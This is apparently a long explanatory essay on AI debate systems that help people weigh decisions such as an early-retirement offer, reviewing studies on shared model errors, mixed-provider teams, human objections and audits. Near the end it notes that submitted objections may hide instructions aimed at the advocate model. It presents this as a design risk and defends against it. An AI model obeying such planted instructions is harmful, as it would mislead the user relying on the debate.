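To avoid relying on that wish, a builder can have each copy list every relevant fact in its own documents before she assigns sides, and give the combined list to both advocates and the user. An advocate then can't protect its case by leaving out a fact.

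The user also has private facts, and a model may not ask for them unless told to. Li and colleagues noticed that the groups that did best asked about missing facts, while weaker ones agreed too soon. A builder could have the model turn each consideration on its list into a question, such as whether anyone depends on the user for care or whether she plans to earn money after leaving. These questions would miss any consideration not on the list, but one open question about her plans for the next few years would give her a chance to mention consulting, even if the model had never thought of the clause.

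### When similar models reinforce a shared mistake

Much research on AI debate concerns a different arrangement, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), developed a theory of how a shared misconception spreads in such groups. They assume that each answer expresses an underlying idea, and that an agent weighs each possible idea by

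its prior belief in the idea × how well the idea fits the question × how well the idea fits each answer it has read

with one factor for every answer. Suppose an agent initially considers the right idea four times as likely as a wrong one. It then reads three mistaken answers, each twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. The odds are now 2 × 2 × 2 / 4, or 2 to 1, in favour of the wrong idea. If the three answers came from copies with the same misconception, they carry little more evidence than one, but the agent has counted all three.

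Estornell and Liu prove, under their assumptions, that the group's final accuracy falls as more members share a misconception. They also show that another round of debate becomes less likely to change the agents' favoured idea as the number of identical agents grows. They expected that adding different models would often not help, because the models' training data overlap so much.

Their remedies were to pass on only the answers that differed most from one another, favour answers closely related to the question, and have a model find and correct mistakes in each answer. Together, these steps raised accuracy on high-school-level exam questions from 74% to 79% with six copies of GPT-3.5, but only from 65% to 66% with six copies of Mistral 7B.

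Advocates with fixed sides can't convert each other in this way, though one may adopt the other's mistaken premise. A builder can still use the first remedy by generating several opening statements for each side and keeping those that differ most. This might preserve an unusual draft that an automatic evaluator would reject.

In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to correct shared misconceptions with a memory of past debates. Their system stores each agent's answers and whether they were right. In a new debate, each agent retrieves similar cases. When most agents agree, the system looks for more varied cases, including ones that ended badly, in case the majority is wrong again. It also labels another agent's answer as high or low confidence if that agent's record on similar questions is clearly good or bad.

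Jin and colleagues separately examined questions that most of the agents initially got wrong. With three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the memory raised final accuracy from 17.7% to 29.4% in economics and from 17.4% to 27.1% in engineering. Despite this substantial improvement, the groups still got more than 70% of these questions wrong. On the engineering questions, the confidence labels made correct agents less likely to switch to a wrong answer, reducing the rate from 41% to 26%.

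The method requires a record of how each past debate turned out. Test questions come with answers, but a woman who retires early may not know for years whether she chose well, and even then she can't see how the alternative would have gone. Jin and colleagues also warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce the errors it was meant to correct. For personal decisions, a builder might do better to store the considerations that earlier users found missing and add them to the list for similar questions. Someone would only have to notice the omission, although Jin and colleagues did not test such a system.

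## Taking the opposing advocate from another provider

Even with better instructions, both advocates have the same model's knowledge and training. A model from another provider has been trained differently, though models from different companies are often more similar than one might expect.

### What a second provider changes

Each provider chooses its own mix of web pages, books and licensed text, and stops collecting at a different date. If the second model's training text is more recent, it may know about the new state law on consulting clauses. Providers also collect their own ratings of which answers people prefer, and write their own rules about what a model should refuse or treat with caution. One provider may have trained its model not to speculate about a relative's health, while another's will point out that a frail father may soon need full-time care.

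But every provider draws on the same public web, so a point that few people have written about will be rare in all of their training data. Providers also use similar rating methods, which probably reward clear, polite and balanced answers and may discourage the same blunt objections in all their models. This fits the essay study, in which five providers' models together found only 73.9% of people's main arguments in the New York Times debates. Whichever models the system uses, the woman with the early-retirement offer still has to tell it that she plans to work as a consultant.

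### A trial with teams of AI doctors

Some of the most direct evidence on mixing providers comes from medicine. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, gave written cases to teams of three AI doctors. A same-provider team had three copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the mixed team had one of each. All the doctors received the same instructions, with no assigned specialties, so the teams differed only in their models.

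The doctors took turns reading the discussion so far and giving a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A fourth model, the supervisor, questioned them, pushed for consensus and wrote the final list after at most 13 turns. The supervisor was always o4-mini in the main tests. Three of the four sets of cases, MME, HMS and LIRICAL, covered rare diseases. The fourth, drawn from DiagnosisArena, had difficult cases that medical journals published in 2024. The table shows how often the final list contained the right diagnosis, with ten entries per list for the rare diseases and five for the journal cases.

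| Cases | Best single model | Best same-provider team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (40) | 47.5% | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| HMS (88) | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| LIRICAL (370) | 54.0% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| DiagnosisArena (165) | 46.1% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

The mixed team came first or tied for first on every set. With a mixed team, the builder also didn't have to guess which provider would do best, since the best same-provider team was Claude's on two sets and OpenAI's on the other two. But most of the margins were small. Chance could explain the mixed team's lead over the best same-provider team on MME (three patients) and DiagnosisArena (two), while its lead on LIRICAL was about 17 patients.

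The comparison also depends on the scoring method. o4-mini graded the lists, and a physician then reviewed the grades for HMS. When Yuan and colleagues instead matched each diagnosis to a standard list of disease names, the OpenAI team outscored the mixed team on HMS, 75.9% to 72.4%.

Two of the three same-provider teams also weren't entirely from one provider, because the Gemini and Claude doctors had an OpenAI supervisor. The researchers repeated the MME test with each model as supervisor. Teams whose doctors and supervisor all came from one provider found 35% of the diagnoses with OpenAI's model, 50% with Google's and 45% with Anthropic's. Teams with doctors from different providers found 57.5% to 65%, depending on the supervisor.

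A single outside model could make a large difference. Three o4-mini doctors found 35% of the MME diagnoses under an o4-mini supervisor and 55% under a Gemini one. Part of the gain probably comes from Gemini's own skill, since it found 47.5% alone, compared with 27.5% for o4-mini.

### One diagnosis recovered and another lost

In one MME case, the patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The right diagnosis was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that leaves gaps in the ribs. Three copies of OpenAI's o4-mini discussed the case for six rounds without ever listing it. In the mixed team, o4-mini again missed it at first, but Gemini identified the chest as an important clue and ranked the syndrome third. Once Gemini had raised it, o4-mini recognised it as the right diagnosis and ranked it first on its next turn.

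Later in the transcript, however, Gemini discussed the patient's "multiple posterior rib gaps", a finding that does not appear in the case description the doctors received. Claude treated it as decisive, and the supervisor cited it in the final verdict. The diagnosis was right, but models from both of the other providers had accepted an invented fact.

In one HMS case, by contrast, the mixed team lost a correct diagnosis. The patient had stretch marks, high levels of uric acid and fats in the blood, and poor kidney function. The right diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. o4-mini ranked this first both alone and in the team of three copies. It also started with this answer in the mixed team, but Gemini ranked the disease sixth and Claude left it out, giving hormonal and metabolic explanations instead. By its second turn, o4-mini had dropped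 the diagnosis too, and the team's final list didn't include it. Losses like this one cancelled out the mixed team's gains over the OpenAI team on HMS, where each team found 68 of the 88 diagnoses.

The mixed team lost the kidney diagnosis by merging three opinions into one list. In a two-sided debate, the diagnosis would have stayed in the transcript after the other side rejected it, so the user would have seen it.

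The MME results give a rough idea of how many correct diagnoses merging loses. Of the 40 cases, the OpenAI team found the right diagnosis in 14 and the Claude team in 23, with 7 in common. A reader of both teams' lists would therefore have seen the right diagnosis in 30 cases, while the mixed team's single list contained it in 26. But that reader would have had up to 20 diagnoses to consider per case instead of ten, and might not have picked the right one.

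### More disagreement, but the same answers

Models from different developers also disagree more openly. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had AI models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each model first answered alone. Then pairs of models took turns replying, and each model labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

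Some pairs were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some were different models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some combined Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. On some turns, a model received a hostile instruction to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. The table shows how the models labelled their replies on those turns.

| Pair | Strongly agree | Leaning agree | Leaning disagree |
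|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| Different models, one family | 19.3% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Different developers | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of the study's 7,797 replies. In every configuration, including groups of three, the models ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons.

Qian then secretly instructed one model in each mixed pair to oppose what the other had just written. The other model disagreed in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% in the ordinary discussions. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

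Fixed answers are no problem in a decision aid, where the advocates have to hold their positions and the user decides. But the study measured agreement and changes of position, not the range of arguments, so it gives no evidence that models from two providers cover more considerations when they disagree more sharply.

In one exchange where a model did change its answer, the other model had pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the first had overlooked. Qian expects models to rarely catch such oversights in each other when they share the same prompt and knowledge. He therefore recommends giving them different information or tools instead of relying on differences between models, though he did not test this. A builder can combine the two approaches by using models from two providers and having each search separately.

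### Why some teams get worse when they talk

Discussion can make a mixed team less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into teams of three. The agents answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, read one another's answers, and revised their own over two rounds. A majority vote decided the team's answer.

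Seven mixed teams took three tests each, and in 15 of these 21 comparisons the team was less accurate after the discussion than before. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, by a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents on the general knowledge test. On the same test, a team with one agent from each model improved from 58% to 63%.

Mixing models may not have caused the losses. The teams of identical models also became less accurate in six of nine comparisons. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports similar losses in teams of ten copies of one model. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% on hard exam questions after reading one another's answers, but 66.7% when each reconsidered only its own.

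A more likely cause is that these agents change their answers to agree with each other. Wynn and colleagues told each agent to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. With one of the models, at least one of the ten copies ended with the right answer on 81% of the exam questions, but the vote chose it on only 62%.

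An advocate with an assigned side does not update its answer, and there is no vote, so these losses are weak evidence against using two providers in a debate.

An advocate from another provider may still adopt its opponent's false premise, much as the AI doctors accepted the rib gaps. The side with the stronger model may also win just by arguing better. A builder can measure this advantage by running each test debate twice, with the models swapping sides. None of these studies had people judge debates between assigned advocates from different providers, which is the comparison a builder most needs.

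### The errors that every model shares

Models that never read each other's work still make some of the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer and called this rate the shared-error floor. Comparing the models' answers cannot reveal these errors, because the models all agree.

The panel had four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solved every problem alone.

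| Test | All four gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Agreement between these models was excellent evidence that an answer was correct on MATH-500, but much weaker evidence on the other two tests. Agreement on MMLU-Pro has a high floor partly because the test is multiple-choice, and models that are wrong often pick the same option.

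Liu examined the six GPQA questions that all four models got wrong in the same way. Two were marking errors, because the models' answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key. On the other four questions, the models made the same assumption or the same omission. For example, all four models gave an amount of energy per mole, the usual convention in chemistry, while the answer key gave it per gram.

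Most people who ask about early retirement may intend to stop working, so advocates from different providers could both assume that the woman does too. Neither would then have a reason to ask whether the agreement restricts later work.

Liu also derived a formula for the floor. For two models with the same accuracy a, it simplifies to

s² × [(1 − a)² + ρ × a × (1 − a)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, and s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the common wrong answer. The part in square brackets is the chance that both models are wrong. For omissions, a is the share of considerations that an advocate raises, and s is 1, because two advocates who both leave out a point have made the same omission.

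The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a second provider helps. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different companies. If each model is right 80% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 14.9% for two copies of one model, 12.3% for two models from one family, and 11.5% for models from two companies. It would be 4% if their errors were independent.

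By this estimate, about three quarters of the improvement comes from switching to any other model, and the remaining quarter from also switching providers. A hospital or bank that wants to avoid a second contract could first try another model from its current provider. The correlations come from mathematics and science tests, but they may differ for arguments about retirement. Switching providers may also matter more for points that a provider's training discourages, since its models probably share the same rules.

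### Two brands that may share one model

A second company's model may share its origins with the first company's. Two companies can build on the same open base model and sell the results under different names. One company may have trained its model on the other's outputs, which engineers call distillation. Or both may have used the same synthetic data, meaning text an AI model wrote for use in training. In each case, the second advocate could share the first one's omissions.

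On the smaller of their two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn@001 and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,100 questions. The two models chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of those questions, or 99.87% of the time, compared with 60% for the average pair. Even two Llama models known to be related agreed on only 97%.

The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. One may derive from the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names. A builder considering such a pair would have to run both models on her own questions. If their answers still matched this closely, the two advocates would be almost as alike as two copies of the same model.

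On the larger leaderboard, which recorded the models' base architectures, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, slightly more than coming from the same company did. A builder should therefore check a model's base architecture as well as its provider.

She can start with the documentation and licence, which may name a base model or mention training on another model's outputs. For open models, she can also compare technical details, such as the set of tokens each model uses. Providers of closed models often disclose little of this, so finding no stated link between two models is only weak evidence that they are unrelated.

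Even with closed models, the builder can check for shared errors by giving several models the same multiple-choice questions and counting how often each pair gives the same wrong answer. If a pair does this far more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, the two models probably have something in common beyond the public web. A typical result does not show that two models are independent, because typical pairs already share many errors.

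### Choosing the second model

Pairing the two best models can be a mistake. In the MME cases, a diagnosis can represent a consideration that an advocate either raises or misses. The counts below follow from the same-provider teams' scores and the overlaps that Yuan and colleagues report.

| Pair of same-provider teams | Diagnoses each found (of 40) | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
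| o4-mini and Claude | 14 and 23 | 10 | 11.1 |
| o4-mini and Gemini | 14 and 19 | 14 | 13.7 |
| Gemini and Claude | 19 and 23 | 16 | 8.9 |

The Gemini and Claude teams had the best individual scores but made the worst pair. Claude found 18 of the 19 diagnoses that Gemini found, so adding Gemini to Claude contributed only one more. Adding the much weaker o4-mini team contributed seven. These numbers are imprecise because there were only 40 cases, but they show why a builder should count the points that both models miss before choosing a pair.

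She also has to count them on the kind of question her users will ask. Of the three models working alone, o4-mini found the fewest diagnoses on MME but the most on HMS, even though both sets consist of rare diseases, so a pair that works well on medical questions may work poorly on questions about pensions.

To choose two models for a debate about early retirement, a builder might collect 30 past questions about leaving a job, each with a list of relevant points written by people. She would have each candidate model argue both sides of every question many times, under its debate instructions, and record how often it misses each point. For each pair of models, she would multiply their miss rates on each point and average the products. She could then run full debates with the few pairs that have the lowest averages, because advocates may raise different points when they have an opponent to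 answer.

The comparison should include two copies of each candidate, because a mixed pair is worth the extra trouble only if it misses fewer points than either same-model pair. Comparing models of similar thoroughness makes it easier to see whether they miss different things.

Liu suggests that a few hundred problems with known answers are enough to predict how a panel will perform. With 198 science questions, the panel's predicted accuracy had a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. Thirty retirement questions with ten considerations each would give 300 items, but the result would be less precise than one from 300 independent items, because a model that misunderstands a question may miss several of its considerations at once.

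When the builder tests many pairs, the best one will probably owe part of its score to luck. Five candidate models make 15 pairs, ten mixed and five of copies. She can choose a pair using half of the questions and check it on the other half. She should repeat the check whenever either provider replaces its model, since a new version may miss different points.

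## Adding objections written by people

Even a second provider's model may leave out a point that few people have written about, but someone who has been through the decision may know it from experience. A former colleague of the woman with the early-retirement offer might remember the consulting clause because it made him lose his first client.

No published trial appears to have added human objections to a debate between AI advocates and measured the difference. The science trial by Carro and colleagues, for example, included none. The closest evidence comes from peer review, where people and AI models criticise the same papers, and from research on computer programs and on disagreement in human groups.

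### Who can supply objections

| Who | In the early-retirement case | Omissions they can fill |
|---|---|---|
| People who have faced a similar decision, or whom this one affects | Former employees who took the offer, her father | Practical points that models rarely produce |
| Domain experts | An employment lawyer, a pension adviser | Facts that the model does not know, such as the new state law |
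| People who hold the opposing view | A colleague who refused the offer | Points that training discourages, and objections to the proposition itself |
| The user | The woman herself | Facts about her plans and her family |

An expert is the best source of facts that a model lacks, but may know little about what it's like to live with the decision. The lawyer will spot the consulting clause but may never ask who looks after her father. Former employees are more likely to think of that. Those who regret leaving may be more eager to respond than those who are happy they left, so the builder should also approach some who haven't volunteered.

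The colleague who refused might say that he turned down the first offer and then got a better one. Neither advocate has much reason to suggest that possibility. Only the woman can describe her own plans, though she can report only what she realises is relevant.

### What people and AI reviewers each miss

The most detailed comparison of human and AI objections comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with their published human reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts. Then 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms without assuming that either the human or the AI reviews were correct.

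On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46.3% of the human criticisms. They raised 59.2% of the human criticisms that met all three standards, so an author with only the AI reviews would have missed about four in ten of these.

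Part of this gap exists because AI reviews were limited to five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The AI reviewers also repeated one another. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human criticisms, so three reviewers whose misses were independent would have raised about 61%.

The AI reviewers commented on the same part of a paper as a human criticism 83.0% of the time, but they identified the same problem less often.

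The human reviewers also missed problems. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 50 conference submissions and 31 journal papers. GPT-5 missed more than half of the human concerns that the researchers' system classed as essential. It raised 46% of those, 34% of the concerns classed as recommended changes and 12% of the minor ones.

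GPT-5 also had much more room to raise concerns, since its conference reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for people. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 matched the other human reviewers' concerns about as often as one more human reviewer did. The reason to ask several people is therefore that each may raise different concerns.

Several studies describe what human reviewers notice more often than AI reviewers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), AI reviewers often complained of weak comparisons with existing methods, while people more often complained of missing analysis of computing costs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that people criticised a lack of novelty more heavily, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tested 12 models, found that they criticised unclear writing more often. In *AI Reviews Are Biased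 Towards the Appendix* (2026), more than half of AI criticisms concerned material in the appendix, compared with 8.4% of human ones, although the human reviews were of papers from earlier years.

These differences suggest that human reviewers focus more on whether a piece of work is worth having, while AI reviewers focus more on whether its details are sound. If this carries over to personal decisions, retired people may be more likely than an AI advocate to ask what the woman would do with her days.

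In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), telling a model to act as an expert made its criticism more systematic but not consistently closer to what people wrote.

Adding one human objector doesn't guarantee that decisive evidence will be raised, because skilled people overlook it too. In the all-human debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read the whole story, which the judge could not see, and many belonged to a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time. In 46% of their mistakes, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. This happened in about 7% of all debates, not counting any omissions in debates where the judge still reached the right answer.

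### Pairing human and AI work

A person can be a good partner for a model even when the person misses more overall, as in the earlier calculation with a human objector. Almeida and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026 with computer programs. They took programs that people had submitted to a contest website before AI coding became common, and had 14 models write programs for the same three problems. A pair failed a test only if both of its programs failed. The researchers calculated

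R = average failure rate of single programs / average failure rate of pairs

so if R is 100, pairs fail a hundredth as often as single programs. The table gives R for two of the problems. The first, called 3n+1, asks for the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from a range of starting numbers. The second, Factovisors, asks whether one number divides the factorial of another.

| Pair | 3n+1, when single programs fail once in 10,000 tests | Factovisors, when single programs fail once in 100,000 tests |
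|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human and one AI program | 6,342 | 407 |
| Two programs with independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A human program and an AI program made the best pair on both problems, though on Factovisors even this pair's failures were far from independent. The two kinds of program often failed on different tests. On 3n+1, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs from commercial models failed those tests only about 2.5% of the time. On the third problem, which concerns the prime factors of factorials, programs from commercial models failed more than a fifth of the time on 98 of the 99 tests, while human programs failed that often on only four.

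Human programs were harmful when the researchers pooled them with the AI programs and drew two at random. On 3n+1, this gave an R of 561, far below the 3,345 for two AI programs, because the human programs tended to fail together. A builder who samples from a mixture of human and AI objections could lose the benefit of the human ones in the same way, so she should reserve a place for them.

A large R can also be misleading. When Almeida and colleagues paired human programs with programs from open models on the 3n+1 problem, R reached 2.9 million, but almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. These are also short contest problems with definite answers, so the results support pairing people with models in principle but don't show how much it would add to a debate.

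### Role-played and sincere dissent

A human objection might also make the user think harder. Research on groups suggests this depends on whether she believes the objector means it.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. The researchers had scripted every message each participant saw from the others. In one version, everyone favoured a low sum. In two others, one person argued for a high sum, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both.

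Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it matters what a devil's advocate really believes. A dissenter working for the researchers typed the same prepared comments in every version of an eight-round discussion about a management problem. She appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. When she was a devil's advocate, the group either knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know her view.

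Participants suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, whose results did not differ from one another. Assigning someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit, even when everyone knew that she believed her own arguments.

Other research has found benefits from devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that devil's advocacy also led to better decisions than free discussion in hidden-profile tasks, though it caused more personal conflict. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since a role-played objection can help more than no objection but less than a sincere one.

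Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied sincere disagreement among 135 groups of three students. Each group had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. In the full set of facts, the best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student received only some of the facts, which made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. Each student first chose a favourite alone, and the researchers used these choices to form the groups.

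| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer, although the rise from 7% to 26% comes from few groups and was barely statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 54%. The rise to 62% is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not randomly assign students to favour the best candidate. Giving everyone all the facts worked better than any kind of disagreement, as it did in the AI groups when every agent shared its facts at the start.

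An AI advocate is a devil's advocate, and the user knows its position was assigned. If users react as Nemeth's participants did, its objections may lead them to defend the choice they already prefer. Instructing the advocate to sound sincere would deceive users, and the 2001 experiment gives little reason to expect it to work, since assigned arguments fell short even when the person making them believed them.

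However, both of Nemeth's experiments measured what people thought of for themselves. The woman gains a decisive fact when she learns that the agreement bars consulting, no matter who tells her. Sincere dissent probably matters more for considerations nobody has written down, because she has to think of those herself. None of these experiments involved AI, so a user might react differently to an AI advocate than to a person playing a role.

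### Collecting and checking the objections

The builder should collect objections before anyone sees the AI debate, because people who read it first will probably respond to the topics it already covers. She should also ask each person separately. Groups tend to discuss the facts that everyone knows, partly because, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, more members can mention them. A question about experience, such as "What did you find out only after you had left?", may bring out more unusual points than a request for the disadvantages of early retirement.

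Next, she splits the answers into single points and removes duplicates. She can use a rule from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who treat two criticisms as the same if they concern the same thing and find the same fault with it, even if the evidence differs. If one contributor writes that the agreement bars consulting for two years, and another that it forced him to turn away clients, these are duplicates, though the builder should keep both pieces of evidence. A third contributor writes that the employer will delete the clause if asked. This concerns the same clause but makes a different point, so it stays on the list even if nobody else mentions it.

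Automatic matching can easily lose rare points. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to match criticisms, and in a test against human labels it recognised 96.8% of different pairs as different. But a unique objection has to survive a comparison with every other objection on the list. If the matcher's errors were independent, the chance that it would wrongly match a unique objection with at least one of 30 others would be

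1 − 0.968³⁰ = 0.62

The real figure is probably lower, because many pairs are so different that the model is unlikely to confuse them, but a person should still approve every merger.

Someone other than an objection's author should then check its facts. In the peer-review study, scientists judged about 8% of the criticisms from the best human reviewers to be wrong or unclear, compared with 21% from the worst and 14% to 18% from the AI reviewers. The builder can check a claim about the law or the agreement against its text. She can't verify a contributor's personal experience that way, but she can label it as one person's experience and explain how the user can find out whether it applies to her. If an objection relies on a rule that has changed, its author may be able to say whether the rest still holds.

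The list may still be too long to show in full. Letting contributors vote on it would favour the points that most of them know, which the advocates have probably raised already. If 20 of 30 contributors mention health insurance and one mentions the consulting clause, the clause will probably rank near the bottom. Automatic evaluators also tend to rate common arguments higher.

It is better to rank objections by how much each would change the decision if it were true, with priority for points that neither advocate raised in a trial run. A person should do the ranking. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on a large AI conference's trial of AI reviews, found that participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but that the AI had difficulty judging which issues mattered most.

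### An advocate's argument or the author's own words

The builder can give a human objection to an advocate to argue, or show it to the user as its author wrote it.

An advocate that restates a person's objection can connect it to the user's situation, and the opposing advocate can answer it. Restating the objection also helps protect a contributor who doesn't want a former employer to recognise them. But the advocate may turn a specific warning into a general one, and it has little reason to use an objection that hurts its own side.

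The closest evidence on this choice comes from *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 24 groups of four people in South Korea made business decisions, such as whom to promote, in an online chat. Three members played senior staff and one played a junior, whose instructions favoured a riskier option and whose bonus seemed to depend on the seniors. In one version, an AI system raised its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send it objections privately, which it rephrased and posted as if they were its own.

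Speaking through the AI lowered the juniors' satisfaction with the group's decision, which they rated at 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.08 among juniors in groups where the AI raised only its own points. They also felt less safe disagreeing than they did without any AI. Some seniors said they ignored the AI's messages or gave them less weight because the messages did not come from a person. One participant complained that the AI had expressed an idea too formally.

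Each version had only about 12 juniors, and the study measured how people felt about the discussion more than what they learned from it. A user making her own decision also has no rank to defend. But the seniors' comments suggest that an objection can be less effective when an AI presents it as its own, and Nemeth's results suggest that it can help if the author believes the objection.

Showing the author's words keeps the details and makes clear that the objection is sincere. The main risk is that one vivid story will have too much influence. If a man describes losing his first client and nobody answers him, the woman may worry more about the clause than its two-year limit warrants.

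A sensible compromise is to show the original text with a short description of the author, such as "took a similar offer in 2024", and let both advocates respond and explain how far his experience applies to the person deciding. If the text is too long, the builder can ask the author to approve a shorter version. If the author needs anonymity, the builder can give his former occupation without naming the employer.

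### Contributors who use AI, manipulation and cost

A contributor who asks a chatbot for ideas may submit arguments the advocates already have. AI use is common among peer reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers used AI, and an earlier analysis which estimated that 6.5% to 16.9% of review text at major conferences showed signs of AI use. Some of these reviewers may have used it only to polish their wording. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* found no shift toward the appendix in human reviews up to 2024, which is mildly reassuring. But AI use may have changed reviews in other ways, and those changes may have grown since then.

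Even partial copying would reduce the benefit. In the earlier retirement example, if half of the contributors passed on a copy's points, the average number of considerations that the model and its human partner both miss would rise from 1.54 to 1.93. Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by using old programs, so a builder who recruits people today may see smaller gains than they did.

The builder can ask contributors not to use AI, but she can't enforce this on an online form. Short telephone interviews and questions about the contributor's own experience make copying AI answers harder. Someone who needs help with writing can send rough notes first and use AI for the final version. The builder can then compare the two and remove any points that the AI added.

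An open form also makes manipulation easier. An employer could submit dozens of cheerful accounts of early retirement, or a financial adviser could submit warnings that direct people to his own services. A submission might also contain hidden instructions for the advocate that reads it. Fichtl and colleagues cite research showing that AI reviewers are vulnerable to such instructions in the papers they review.

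Inviting known contributors and asking about their conflicts of interest would prevent much of this. Removing duplicates also helps, because 40 copies of one argument then count as a single point. A person should read each submission before any model does, and the system should give it to the advocates as quoted material, though some hidden instructions may still get through.

Expert time is the largest expense. The scientists who rated the peer reviews spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, or about 4.3 hours per set, and they were only assessing objections that others had written. Few people could pay for that much help with one decision, but a builder can reuse the objections when many people face the same decision. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends ten hours on a list of objections about early-retirement offers, and 1,000 people use it, the list costs $3 per person. The lawyer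 would have to update the list whenever the law changed.

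## Testing a debate for missing considerations and telling the user the result

A builder can improve her prompts, add a second provider's model or collect objections from people and still not know how much her debates leave out. To find out, she can audit a sample of debates by comparing each one with a list of considerations written by people who hadn't seen the debate.

### The audit, in order

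The audit starts with questions that users have asked, because questions the builder writes herself will probably resemble the ones she had in mind when she designed the system. She can draw users' questions at random from her records, remove identifying details, and add a few extra of rare but serious kinds. She should choose the sample before reading any of the debates, so that a bad debate can't influence whether its question stays in.

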